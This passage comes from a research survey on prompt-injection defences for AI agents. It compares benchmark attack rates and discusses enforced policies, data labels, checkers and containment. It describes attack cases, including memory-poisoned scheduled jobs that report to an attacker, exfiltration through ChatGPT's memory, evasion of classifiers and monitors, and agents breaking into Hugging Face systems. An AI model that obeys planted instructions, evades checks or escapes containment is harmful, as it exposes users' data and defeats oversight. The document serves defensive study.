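Developers have since replaced the leading models from that competition. Gray Swan regularly runs new competitions and uses the successful attacks to update its benchmark. The Gray Swan figures for Astra and Opus 5 come from that benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) compares the July figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all within 15 attempts.

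By September, the figure for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the benchmark now included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also begun testing with safety classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, so newer attacks may not account for the whole increase. Fable 5.1 did better, at 1.0%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

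People invented these attacks by adapting to a model, but the benchmark replays them unchanged. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions didn't target, because targeted models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the published figures measure how well a model resists attacks aimed at other models, which is easier than resisting an attacker who adapts to that model.

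The same system card includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on the 40 coding scenarios used in the tests. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports results for an older version of Shade and for a stronger one that had trained longer and on more varied attacks.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attack success rate | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | 2.68% of attempts | 27 of 40 |
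| Stronger Shade | 90.93% of attempts | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, with probes on | 18.21% of attempts | 40 of 40 |

The probes, which scan tool results for injections, stopped most of the successful attempts but didn't make any scenario safe from all 200.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and a useful stress test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts increase the risk that someone will notice, which are reasonable objections to treating 90.93% as a forecast. But attackers can often practise on their own copy of a product, as Aim's researchers did when they studied Copilot for months before reporting EchoLeak. Attackers would still have to guess what is in the victim's files and what the victim will ask.

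The results are also harder to interpret because Anthropic's classifiers passed many of these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may well be very robust, but the classifiers look for signs of hacking, so they may have diverted the most dangerous requests and left it the easier ones. Opus 5 also failed on some requests that it answered itself. A user whose data leaks is harmed about as much whichever model answered.

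Browser agents show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The July result of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios was reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September, with safeguards off, attacks worked on Opus 5 in seven of 110 different scenarios. Testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the September test didn't involve attackers adapting to Opus 5 either.

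The latest models have had less outside testing. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported that attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, generated the attacks beforehand, so this is another test with fixed attacks. The rate against Opus 5 was also 10.0%, five times Gray Swan's July figure for that model, so the success rate evidently depends a great deal on who wrote the attacks.

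### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, this formula would have given $1 - 0.953^{10} \approx 38\%$ for ten and $1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%$ for a hundred.

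The gap arises because the average of 4.7% combines situations that are easy to attack with others that are hard or impossible. Suppose 63% of the situations are vulnerable, with each attempt succeeding about 7.5% of the time, and the remaining 37% resist every attack in the test. The average for one attempt is then still 4.7%, but after $k$ attempts the success rate is

$$0.63 \times \left(1 - 0.925^k\right)$$

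| Attempts | If all situations were alike | If 63% were vulnerable | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63.0% |

The split was chosen to match the results for one and a hundred attempts, but it also comes very close for ten. Other mixtures of easy and hard situations could fit too, and three figures aren't enough to tell whether the rate would stop at 63% or keep rising.

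Repeated attempts are therefore less dangerous on average than the simple formula suggests. But in this example, if an agent is in a vulnerable situation, at least one of a hundred attempts against it would almost certainly succeed. A company that knows only the average can't tell whether its own agent is in such a situation.

The attacks in this test also didn't change in response to failure. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan selected them from an existing pool because they had worked on several models. Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute this test's figures to Shade's adaptive coding test. In the Shade test, with the model's extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 10.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 45%.

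An adaptive attacker can do better than these replayed attacks by using each failure to improve the next attempt. An attack written for a specific situation might succeed even where every attack in the pool failed.

### Replies to auto mode's zero

None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta", wrote that he would love to believe that problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he doubts that it can stop attacks in which the harmful step looks like a normal part of the work. For example, he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's instructions tell it to.

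Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Johann Rehberger later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts against Claude Code in auto mode.

Heaton thinks Trajectory Labs and Rehberger could both be reporting their results honestly, and this seems right. Trajectory Labs used attacks prepared against an older model, while Rehberger looked for one that would work on the current product. His sample is too small to give a precise success rate, and it doesn't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. But one reliable attack is enough to show that Trajectory Labs' result of zero didn't apply to attackers who study the system.

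Anthropic's September browser tests also used attacks prepared against an older model. With auto mode on, none succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in 110 scenarios. Across all these tests, auto mode stops nearly all the attacks. That should make mass attacks with recycled text much less profitable, but it doesn't show that auto mode would stop someone like Rehberger.

Willison responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This assumes that enforced limits withstand a persistent attacker better than trained models do, but there is much less evidence about the limits than about the models.

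### Enforced policies under attack

In theory, repeating an attack shouldn't help against a fixed rule. If a policy allows no email at all, the software blocks the thousandth attempt to send one as it did the first. In the formula above, $p$ is zero, so the result is zero for any $k$. An attacker would instead need to find an action the policy allows, a wrong label, or a point where a model still makes the decision.

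However, the published results for these systems mostly come from static tests. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers were just as confident about detectors and trained models before adaptive attacks broke them. One exception is Progent, whose developers attacked the language model that writes its policies and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a small independent version of that test. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the policy-writing model would permit it. The figures are averages over three runs:

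| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. But the office tasks can't show whether Progent works, because the agent carried on answering the user's question and no attack succeeded there even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, attacks succeeded on average about 39% of the time with no defence. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded about 6% of the time and the adaptive attack about 4%.

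The bigger weakness is the attack, a single template written by hand with no automated search to improve it. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording meant to persuade the policy-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which makes it a weak test, so the 2.6% may reflect the attack's weakness as much as Progent's strength. The researchers call the result consistent with the idea that enforced policies are harder to break, but not proof of it.

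The branch-steering attacks on computer-use agents needed only a click that the plan already permitted, so an attack can cause harm without breaking a fixed rule.

### The test that would settle it

Enforced policies still lack a large, independent adaptive test on a strong model. Narisetty and colleagues found no standard test of this kind and propose one that would cover Progent, CaMeL and any similar systems that outsiders can run. In this test, attackers would know the policy and use automated search against the whole system. They would also try to get false labels onto their text, persuade users to approve exceptions, and find leaks through the system's observable behaviour. The researchers say the next step after their own small study is to test attacks that use only permitted actions.

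To settle the disagreement, the same attackers would also need to face trained models and automatic checkers on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts. Progent's 2.6% and the rates above 90% that Nasr and colleagues found come from tests with different models, tasks and attackers. Human attackers should also take part, since they succeeded where the automated search failed.

The results should separate attacks that broke a rule from attacks that did harm within the rules. If attackers often broke the rules, the enforcement would be unreliable, and the low attack success rates so far would mostly reflect weak attacks. If they could do harm only through permitted actions, the enforcement would have worked, and further progress would depend on writing better policies. If they rarely did either but still defeated the trained models and checkers, the case for enforced policies would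 be much stronger than it is now.

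## What enforced policies cost in unfinished tasks and interruptions

A rule that stops a hijacked agent from sending an email can also block an email the user wanted to send. People might switch off even policies that stopped every attacker if the agent left too much work undone or kept asking for permission.

### Reported losses

CaMeL, which writes its whole plan before reading any outside text, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% without a defence. That drop is equivalent to losing one in twelve of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues, who collected the overheads that developers report.

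The same list gives a loss of only about 2% for RTBAS, another label-based system. But RTBAS partly relies on a language model to judge how labels should spread, so its guarantee is weaker.

Other tests found larger losses. Kolluri and colleagues report that published systems reduce the number of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports results on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates work on industrial equipment to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models apparently cope better with having to plan in advance, so the loss may keep shrinking.

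None of that loss came from blocked actions, because the researchers had not switched on any security policies. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data. In some runs, a specialised agent couldn't find readings for the requested dates, so it returned readings for nearby dates, and the main agent's program carried on with the wrong data. CaMeL's planner also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so someone had to describe those formats before the system worked reasonably well.

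### The missing approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, argue that most of these comparisons between defended and undefended agents are unfair. The defended agent must finish each task without human help and fails if a policy blocks a necessary step, while the undefended agent may take any action. In a real product, the undefended agent would often have to ask a person before each consequential action, so its score is realistic only if it gets every approval it needs.

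They propose two measures that count those approvals. Suppose an agent attempts $n$ tasks and completes the set $S$. Let $v_i$ be the number of times a person has to step in during task $i$. The first measure, the human-in-the-loop load, adds up the interventions on completed tasks:

$$\text{load} = \sum_{i \in S} v_i$$

The second is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ interventions each:

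$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{|\{i \in S : v_i \leq k\}|}{n}$$

TCR stands for "task completion rate". If an agent attempts five tasks and completes four of them, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 interventions, its load is 4 and its completion rates are:

| Interventions allowed per task | Tasks completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 3 or more | 4 of 5 | 80% |

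The older comparisons would give this agent 40% if it had a defence and 80% if it didn't.

The load excludes failed tasks because the researchers expect a user to notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. An agent can therefore lower its load by failing at tasks that need approvals, so the load is informative only alongside the completion rate.

### An agent that knows the rules

The planner in FIDES works without information about which policies the software will enforce, so it may open a stranger's email unnecessarily and then no longer be able to send a message without approval. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid such mistakes.

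Prudentia shows its planner the policy for each tool and the label on the planner's context. Before the planner opens a hidden variable, it must give a reason for opening it and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. As a result, the planner often avoids opening the variable, for example by having the quarantined model extract a value that the planner can pass on without reading.

If the planner does need to read the text, it can either ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the context trusted, or read it without asking, in which case later consequential actions will need approval. For the email with a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, so the task counts as complete at $k = 1$ instead of $k = 10$.

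Asking for endorsement isn't always the better choice. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from the inbox. Outsiders could have written the calendar entries and the email, but the agent only has to report what it finds. Because no consequential action would follow, Prudentia read the text without asking and finished the task with no interventions.

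### Results with and without approvals

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The ordinary agent needed approval for every consequential action, while the other three needed it only when an action broke a policy. These are the averages over five runs with GPT-5:

| Agent | Completed with no interventions | With at most one | With no limit | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
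| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With the same limit on human approvals for both, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent, leading by 22 percentage points when no approvals were allowed and by nearly seven when they were unlimited. Under the older method, the result would be a 15-point loss for FIDES, at 57.1% against 72.3% for the ordinary agent. Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals.

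The advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, an older model, and unlimited approvals, the ordinary agent completed 72.2% of the tasks, Prudentia 61.4% and FIDES 56.3%. Approvals couldn't close that gap because the weaker model struggled to work with text it couldn't see. Prudentia also did worse than FIDES when no interventions were allowed (42.5% against 50.3%), so making an agent aware of the policies doesn't help much if its model plans badly.

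Prudentia's planning uses a lot of text. The researchers roughly estimated that a task with GPT-4o cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the ordinary agent with labels, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. They hadn't yet tried to reduce these costs. A few extra cents per task is a small price if it saves an employee from answering a prompt, but the total might matter to a company running millions of routine tasks.

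The team also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The ordinary agent needed an average of one to four approvals per task, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. With every model, it also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the planted instructions that disrupted the ordinary agent did not reach Prudentia's planner.

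WASP is an easy test for this design because the user only ever wants to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent can do both without reading what strangers wrote. The result shows that hiding text doesn't hinder the agent when it doesn't need to read it.

### Approvals that nobody gave

No people took part in these experiments. The researchers counted each action that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would allow the legitimate ones and stop any that came from an attack. That assumption seems far too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

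The assumption favors the ordinary agent most, since that agent relies on people for every consequential action. Prudentia requires human intervention much less often, so people have fewer chances to approve something carelessly. But the load counts every intervention equally, although a mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a mistaken approval. Kolluri and colleagues leave prompt design to future work, but suggest showing where the data came from.

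They also point out that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. A company that uses approvals to catch an agent's misunderstandings would still need them, and would avoid fewer interruptions than the table suggests.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo may underestimate how much these defences interfere with an agent's work, because the agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks from the user's request alone. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that need new planning along the way. Costa and colleagues' count of data-dependent tasks implies about 20.

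All 60 tasks in AgentDyn need such planning. They cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's. In a typical case, an agent tries to make a payment and the bank replies that it has emailed a one-time code. The agent has to find the email and enter the code, although the user never mentioned either. Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from outside, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't succeed.

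With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| ProtectAI detector | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard detector | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 detector | 58.3% | 14.5% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its perfect security score means little here. Progent's policy-writing model had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT, which starts from a plan as CaMeL does but can approve departures from it, preserved more of the agent's usefulness.

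Detectors also had serious drawbacks. ProtectAI and PIGuard couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, and blocked nearly all the work. PromptGuard 2 let the work through, but also most of the attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, offered the best compromise among the defences in the original test, completing 55.0% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. *AgentWatcher* (2026) later reported 48.3% task completion and a 0.0% attack success rate for a monitor that uses a set of rules to check for injections. But it was tested against one standard attack, and other detectors with similar results did much worse once attackers adapted.

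Kolluri and colleagues' objection also applies to AgentDyn. Agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so its researchers instructed them to finish every task without asking. The defended agents were therefore tested at $k = 0$, while the undefended agent could act freely. An agent should also check with the user before following some of the outside instructions. In one example, an email contains a friend's account name and password and asks the recipient to use them to buy her a light bulb.

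Approvals would probably help Progent, since a person could allow a call that the policy had wrongly blocked. They would help CaMeL much less, because it has no way to get approval for a step that isn't in its plan. FIDES and Prudentia, which can change their plans as they go, would be more interesting to try, but the test didn't include them.

Policies that cover only a few dangerous actions can also cause little disruption. *LivePI* (2026) describes a two-layer defence for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In its tests, adding seven custom rules for resources such as cryptocurrency wallets and firewall settings reduced the attack success rate to zero. The defence caused little loss on a separate set of 123 everyday tasks in areas such as writing, research and email. Most everyday tasks presumably don't involve firewalls or wallets, so these rules rarely interfere with them.

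### What automatic checkers block by mistake

Kolluri and colleagues compared Prudentia with an agent that asks the user before every consequential action, but many agents no longer work that way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan by 12 November. For users in auto mode, the alternative to enforced policies is an automatic checker that seldom interrupts them.

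Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own test. If errors were independent, a session with 100 harmless actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block ($1 - 0.996^{100} \approx 33\%$). Anthropic says that a wrongful block usually leads to only a single retry. A missing step in a CaMeL plan, however, can make the whole task fail.

A low rate of wrongful blocks is less impressive if the checker also lets harmful actions through. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless code in the tool.

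| Checker | Safe twins blocked | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| Language model that reads the full conversation | 61.8% | 17.6% |
| The same model, shown the command's effects | 1.0% | 7.8% |

The auto mode figures come from a version that used other companies' models as the agent and the checker, so they don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. But they show a weakness of judging a command by its text. A lenient checker misses harmful commands, while a strict one also blocks their safe counterparts.

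The last row shows Caper, the researchers' own system. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection, records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and gives the checker a short report. If the checker rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In a separate test, this raised the cost per task only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. Caper works for commands whose effects stay inside that copy, but it can't undo a sent email.

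Even Caper reduced the amount of work finished in that separate test of 682 requests, each of which could lead to harm. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 19.7% to 6.7%, while the share completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. That loss of about nine points is close to CaMeL's seven on AgentDojo, but these tasks were far more dangerous, and stopping may have been the right decision in some of them.

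## Who sets the labels and policies, and whether they cover every route

Enforced policies prevent an agent from doing some useful work, but they guarantee that certain actions won't happen, whatever an attacker writes. This guarantee holds only if someone labels the data correctly and writes a policy that matches what the user wants, and if the software checks every route by which the agent can act. The tests described so far mostly assume that these conditions are met.

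### Labels at the source

Most systems label data by how it arrived. An early design, *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), labels tool descriptions as trusted and data from outside sources as untrusted. It also trusts the output of the tool that sends email, which only confirms that the message was sent. Such rules are easy to check, but they can label malicious text as trusted. For example, Kim and colleagues list attacks that put malicious instructions in a tool's name or description.

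The user's own messages have a similar weakness. Suppose a buyer copies a supplier's email into the chat and asks the assistant to deal with it. The software labels the whole message trusted, including the supplier's text, so a trusted-action policy allows whatever the agent does in response. If the agent had fetched the same email itself, the policy would have blocked any consequential action. Software could record that the text came from the clipboard, but that wouldn't show who wrote it. Users could mark pasted text as untrusted, but this would again depend on people being careful every time.

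A user can also bring in a stranger's text by referring to it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an attacker who emails a tip about a "daily health check" that includes a web address. The agent saves a summary in its memory. Days later, its owner asks it to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw, the open-source agent studied in the paper, treats this as the owner's request, even though the attacker chose the address.

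The researchers gave a leading model the request, the stored note and OpenClaw's own security warning. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid job with the attacker's address.

Software also needs a rule for data that nobody has labelled. Microsoft's Agent Framework trusts such data by default. If a company adds a tool for reading support tickets and forgets the label, the agent's context stays trusted after it reads a customer's ticket, and an instruction in that ticket can make the agent delete files that the policy was supposed to protect. Maloyan and Namiot's design treats unlabelled data as untrusted. That seems the better default, because people notice when a missing label stops an agent from working, but they may never notice one that leaves files unprotected.

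The strict default makes every new tool more work to add. *APPA* (2026) accepts tools that nobody has annotated yet, an idea borrowed from programming languages that let developers add type information gradually. This makes labels easier to adopt, but no guarantee can cover what an unannotated tool doesn't declare.

Labels can also be too coarse. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that gives each network endpoint a single label, whatever page the agent requests. If one site serves both a project's documentation and strangers' comments, the label will be too strict for the documentation or too lenient for the comments.

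To save work, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lets software infer labels from tools or existing access lists. But if a company has accidentally shared its salary file with all staff, a label inferred from the access list will also let all staff read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation could justify a more permissive label, but warns that a signature shows where text came from, not whether it is safe.

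### Policies for open-ended requests

Even perfect labels don't determine which actions the user wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what an ideal policy would have to achieve. Let $N$ be the instructions in ordinary language and $P$ the formal policy. For every action $a$ and every state $s$ that the agent could reach,

$$P \text{ allows } a \text{ in } s \iff N \text{ authorises } a \text{ in } s$$

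Suppose a user says, "Pay the invoices that look right." A formal policy can cap the amount and restrict payments to known suppliers, but it can't apply "look right" until somebody defines it. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" are also hard to define because their meaning depends on the situation. A policy can't list every possible action either, since agents combine tools as they work and can visit any web address. Users often leave out steps they expect the agent to work out, for instance by reading a website's instructions, so the policy would have to authorise steps the user didn't know about.

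A language model can write a policy for each request, as in Progent. But without a precise statement of what the user wants, nobody can prove that the model will write the right policy. Checking the policy against the request with software doesn't remove the problem, because the request may be ambiguous, and the system can then exactly enforce a policy that is partly a guess.

Having a model write the policy brings back less uncertainty than having it judge every action, as long as it writes the policy before the agent reads anything from outside. Open-ended tasks weaken this protection because the agent discovers partway through that it needs more permissions, and an attacker may have written the text that revealed the need.

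Exceptions to a policy can also make it depend on a model again. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* adds a separate model that compares an outgoing message with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked", since an explanation could itself leak information. The model can catch a paraphrase that a search for fixed patterns would miss. But whether the paraphrase is sent then depends on the model's judgement, and an attacker may have influenced the message.

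For now, exact policies work best for narrow jobs. A company can write down what an agent that files invoices may do, but an instruction like "handle my inbox" is too open-ended for an exact policy.

### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, the line `total = price + tax` shows that the total doesn't depend on the customer's name. A language model contains no such line. It produces each word using attention, which weighs the earlier text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that attention uses every input at least a little. Software therefore can't easily rule out any input as an influence on the output, so labels accumulate as the agent reads, which researchers call label creep.

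In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. Once an agent received any, everything it did afterwards counted as sensitive. Spreading the work over more agents helped by reducing the number of calls labelled sensitive, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents.

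The drawback is the number of connections to monitor. Five agents that can all communicate directly have 10 connections, and 20 agents have 190. Labels also kept spreading even in the best possible layout, where agents communicated directly and only when the task required it. The simulation didn't run a real language model or allow any exceptions, so it can't predict how much work a real product would lose.

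### Dropping the labels of inputs that didn't matter

An output doesn't need the label of an input that had no effect on it. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, describes a method that keeps only the labels of influential inputs. According to Costa and colleagues, the software works out which messages influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from only those messages.

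This preserves most of the strict guarantee, because the second answer can't copy anything from a message the model didn't receive. The selection can still reveal a little about the messages the software leaves out, because it depends partly on them. In tests with an agent, the method did better in more than 85% of cases than a baseline in which the model itself predicted the label.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence without generating a new answer. The method slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how much the probabilities of the next word shift. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. The method attributes 82 bits of influence to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

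The score comes with a computer-checked upper bound on the information that can flow:

$$I(U;Y) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(E + \tau M) + o(\tau)$$

$U$ is a small random change to the passage, with variance $\tau$, and $Y$ is the next word. $I(U;Y)$ is how much information $Y$ gives about $U$. $M$ describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction, $E$ is the identity matrix, and $o(\tau)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\tau$ as $\tau$ shrinks.

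The bound covers only tiny changes around the actual text, whereas an attacker can replace a whole sentence. Xu and colleagues also found that the score falls close to zero when the model is confident. For an answer with two possible values, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the score for small changes is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. The score can therefore be 250 times smaller even if the passage alone decided the answer. Such confidence is common. In about a fifth of the Qwen3-8B outputs that they studied, all the alternatives together had a probability below 1%.

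A low score is therefore not a safe reason to drop a label. High scores are more useful because they can direct a checker to suspicious text. When Štorek and colleagues showed a language model only the one to three most influential passages, it detected violations about as well as when it read the whole record, or better, and used as little as 27% of the tokens. However, a model again made the final decision.

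Xu and colleagues' system, Sightline, measures attention and learns from labelled examples which inputs the output depended on. A user sets the maximum share of real flows it may miss. With the limit at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. On an agent running AgentDojo tasks, with the limit at 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked consequential actions with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

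Sightline replaces the strict guarantee with an average miss rate, which holds only if new data resemble the data used to set the limit. An attacker has an incentive to make the data different by searching for text whose influence the system overlooks. The AgentDojo test replayed recorded attacks, so it doesn't show how well Sightline would withstand such a search.

Better measurement also can't help when inputs really do affect the output. In the ordinary programs that Xu and colleagues studied, only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the model's output, so even a perfect method would have had to keep most of the labels. The share of inputs with no effect may be larger for agents that read long documents. Where it isn't, the remaining options are to hide text from the planner or make exceptions.

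*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's records after the agent has finished. It first looks for copied or paraphrased outside text in the agent's actions. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have done the same thing if the outside text had been neutral. This second check can reveal that a web page changed which tool the agent used, even when none of the page's words appear in the action.

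In 400 scenarios, half with a real flow, NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms. The researchers' version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106, but the comparison looks unfair to FIDES. That version flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it also labels everything the model produces after reading untrusted text, so it shouldn't miss a changed choice of tool within the same session.

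NeuroTaint gives up the strict guarantee entirely. It runs too late to block an action, and the model it consults reads the attacker's text. It is better suited to investigating an incident or finding which source caused it.

### Memory and scheduled tasks

Labels on an agent's context usually disappear when the session ends, but the agent's notes remain. If the agent saves a summary of a stranger's email without the email's label, it may treat the summary as trusted in a later session.

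One of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* exploited a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's macOS app. An instruction on an untrusted web page or in a document could get into the app's "Memories" feature, which stores facts about the user. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

Labels have to be stored with the data. *Flowsh* saves a file's labels alongside the file and prevents the agent's shell from changing them. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps labels from earlier requests and checks each new plan against them. Summaries must also inherit their sources' labels, or an agent could make a malicious email look trustworthy by rewriting it.

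Maloyan and Namiot apply this to the health-check attack. In their design, the note in memory and any job the agent builds from it keep the email's label. The software creates the job only if every source is trusted or the owner approves that exact job, including the web address, through a separate device that the model can't control. Each approval works only once.

They prove that this works under seven conditions, including that every read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints. So far they have built five of the checkpoints and have not tested the design against real attackers. An owner might also approve a long list of details without noticing the address.

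Labels that persist across sessions make over-tainting worse. Under Biba's low-water mark, restarting a program restored its trust level, but a restart doesn't help an assistant that reloads its old notes. After a year of reading strangers' emails, it might begin every session already tainted.

### Checking every route out

A check protects only the routes that pass through it, so checking tool calls alone would have missed EchoLeak. Scheduled jobs need a check when the agent creates them, because they may later run without the agent. Maloyan and Namiot's list of actions to check also includes installing add-ons, changing settings and running commands. They require a sandbox around the whole agent too, because code that bypasses the checks would otherwise escape the policy.

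Covering every route is hard because an agent can often do the same thing in several ways. It might send a file with an email tool, a shell command, a program it has written or a browser. The operating system can detect the network connection, but not that the file contains another supplier's prices. The email tool can check the recipient, but only for files sent by email. Defenders therefore have to combine checks at several levels and make sure that no route is left uncovered.

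*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that containment was incomplete in the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. The other reading is that containment will fail against any sufficiently capable agent.

The second reading can fit any escape, because there will always be some gap to blame afterwards. To test it, designers would have to state in advance which routes they had covered and which components they trusted, and let outside experts look for omissions. Capable agents would then try to escape the reviewed system in an isolated test.

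If the models escaped only through gaps the experts had already found, that would suggest the containment was just unfinished. Repeated escapes through gaps that careful reviewers had missed would support the more pessimistic view. Results from several generations of models would be especially useful. If escapes became rarer as designers fixed the gaps, even while models improved, containment would be keeping up with the models' abilities. If each generation kept finding new ways out, complete containment might still be possible in principle, but companies couldn't rely on having achieved it.
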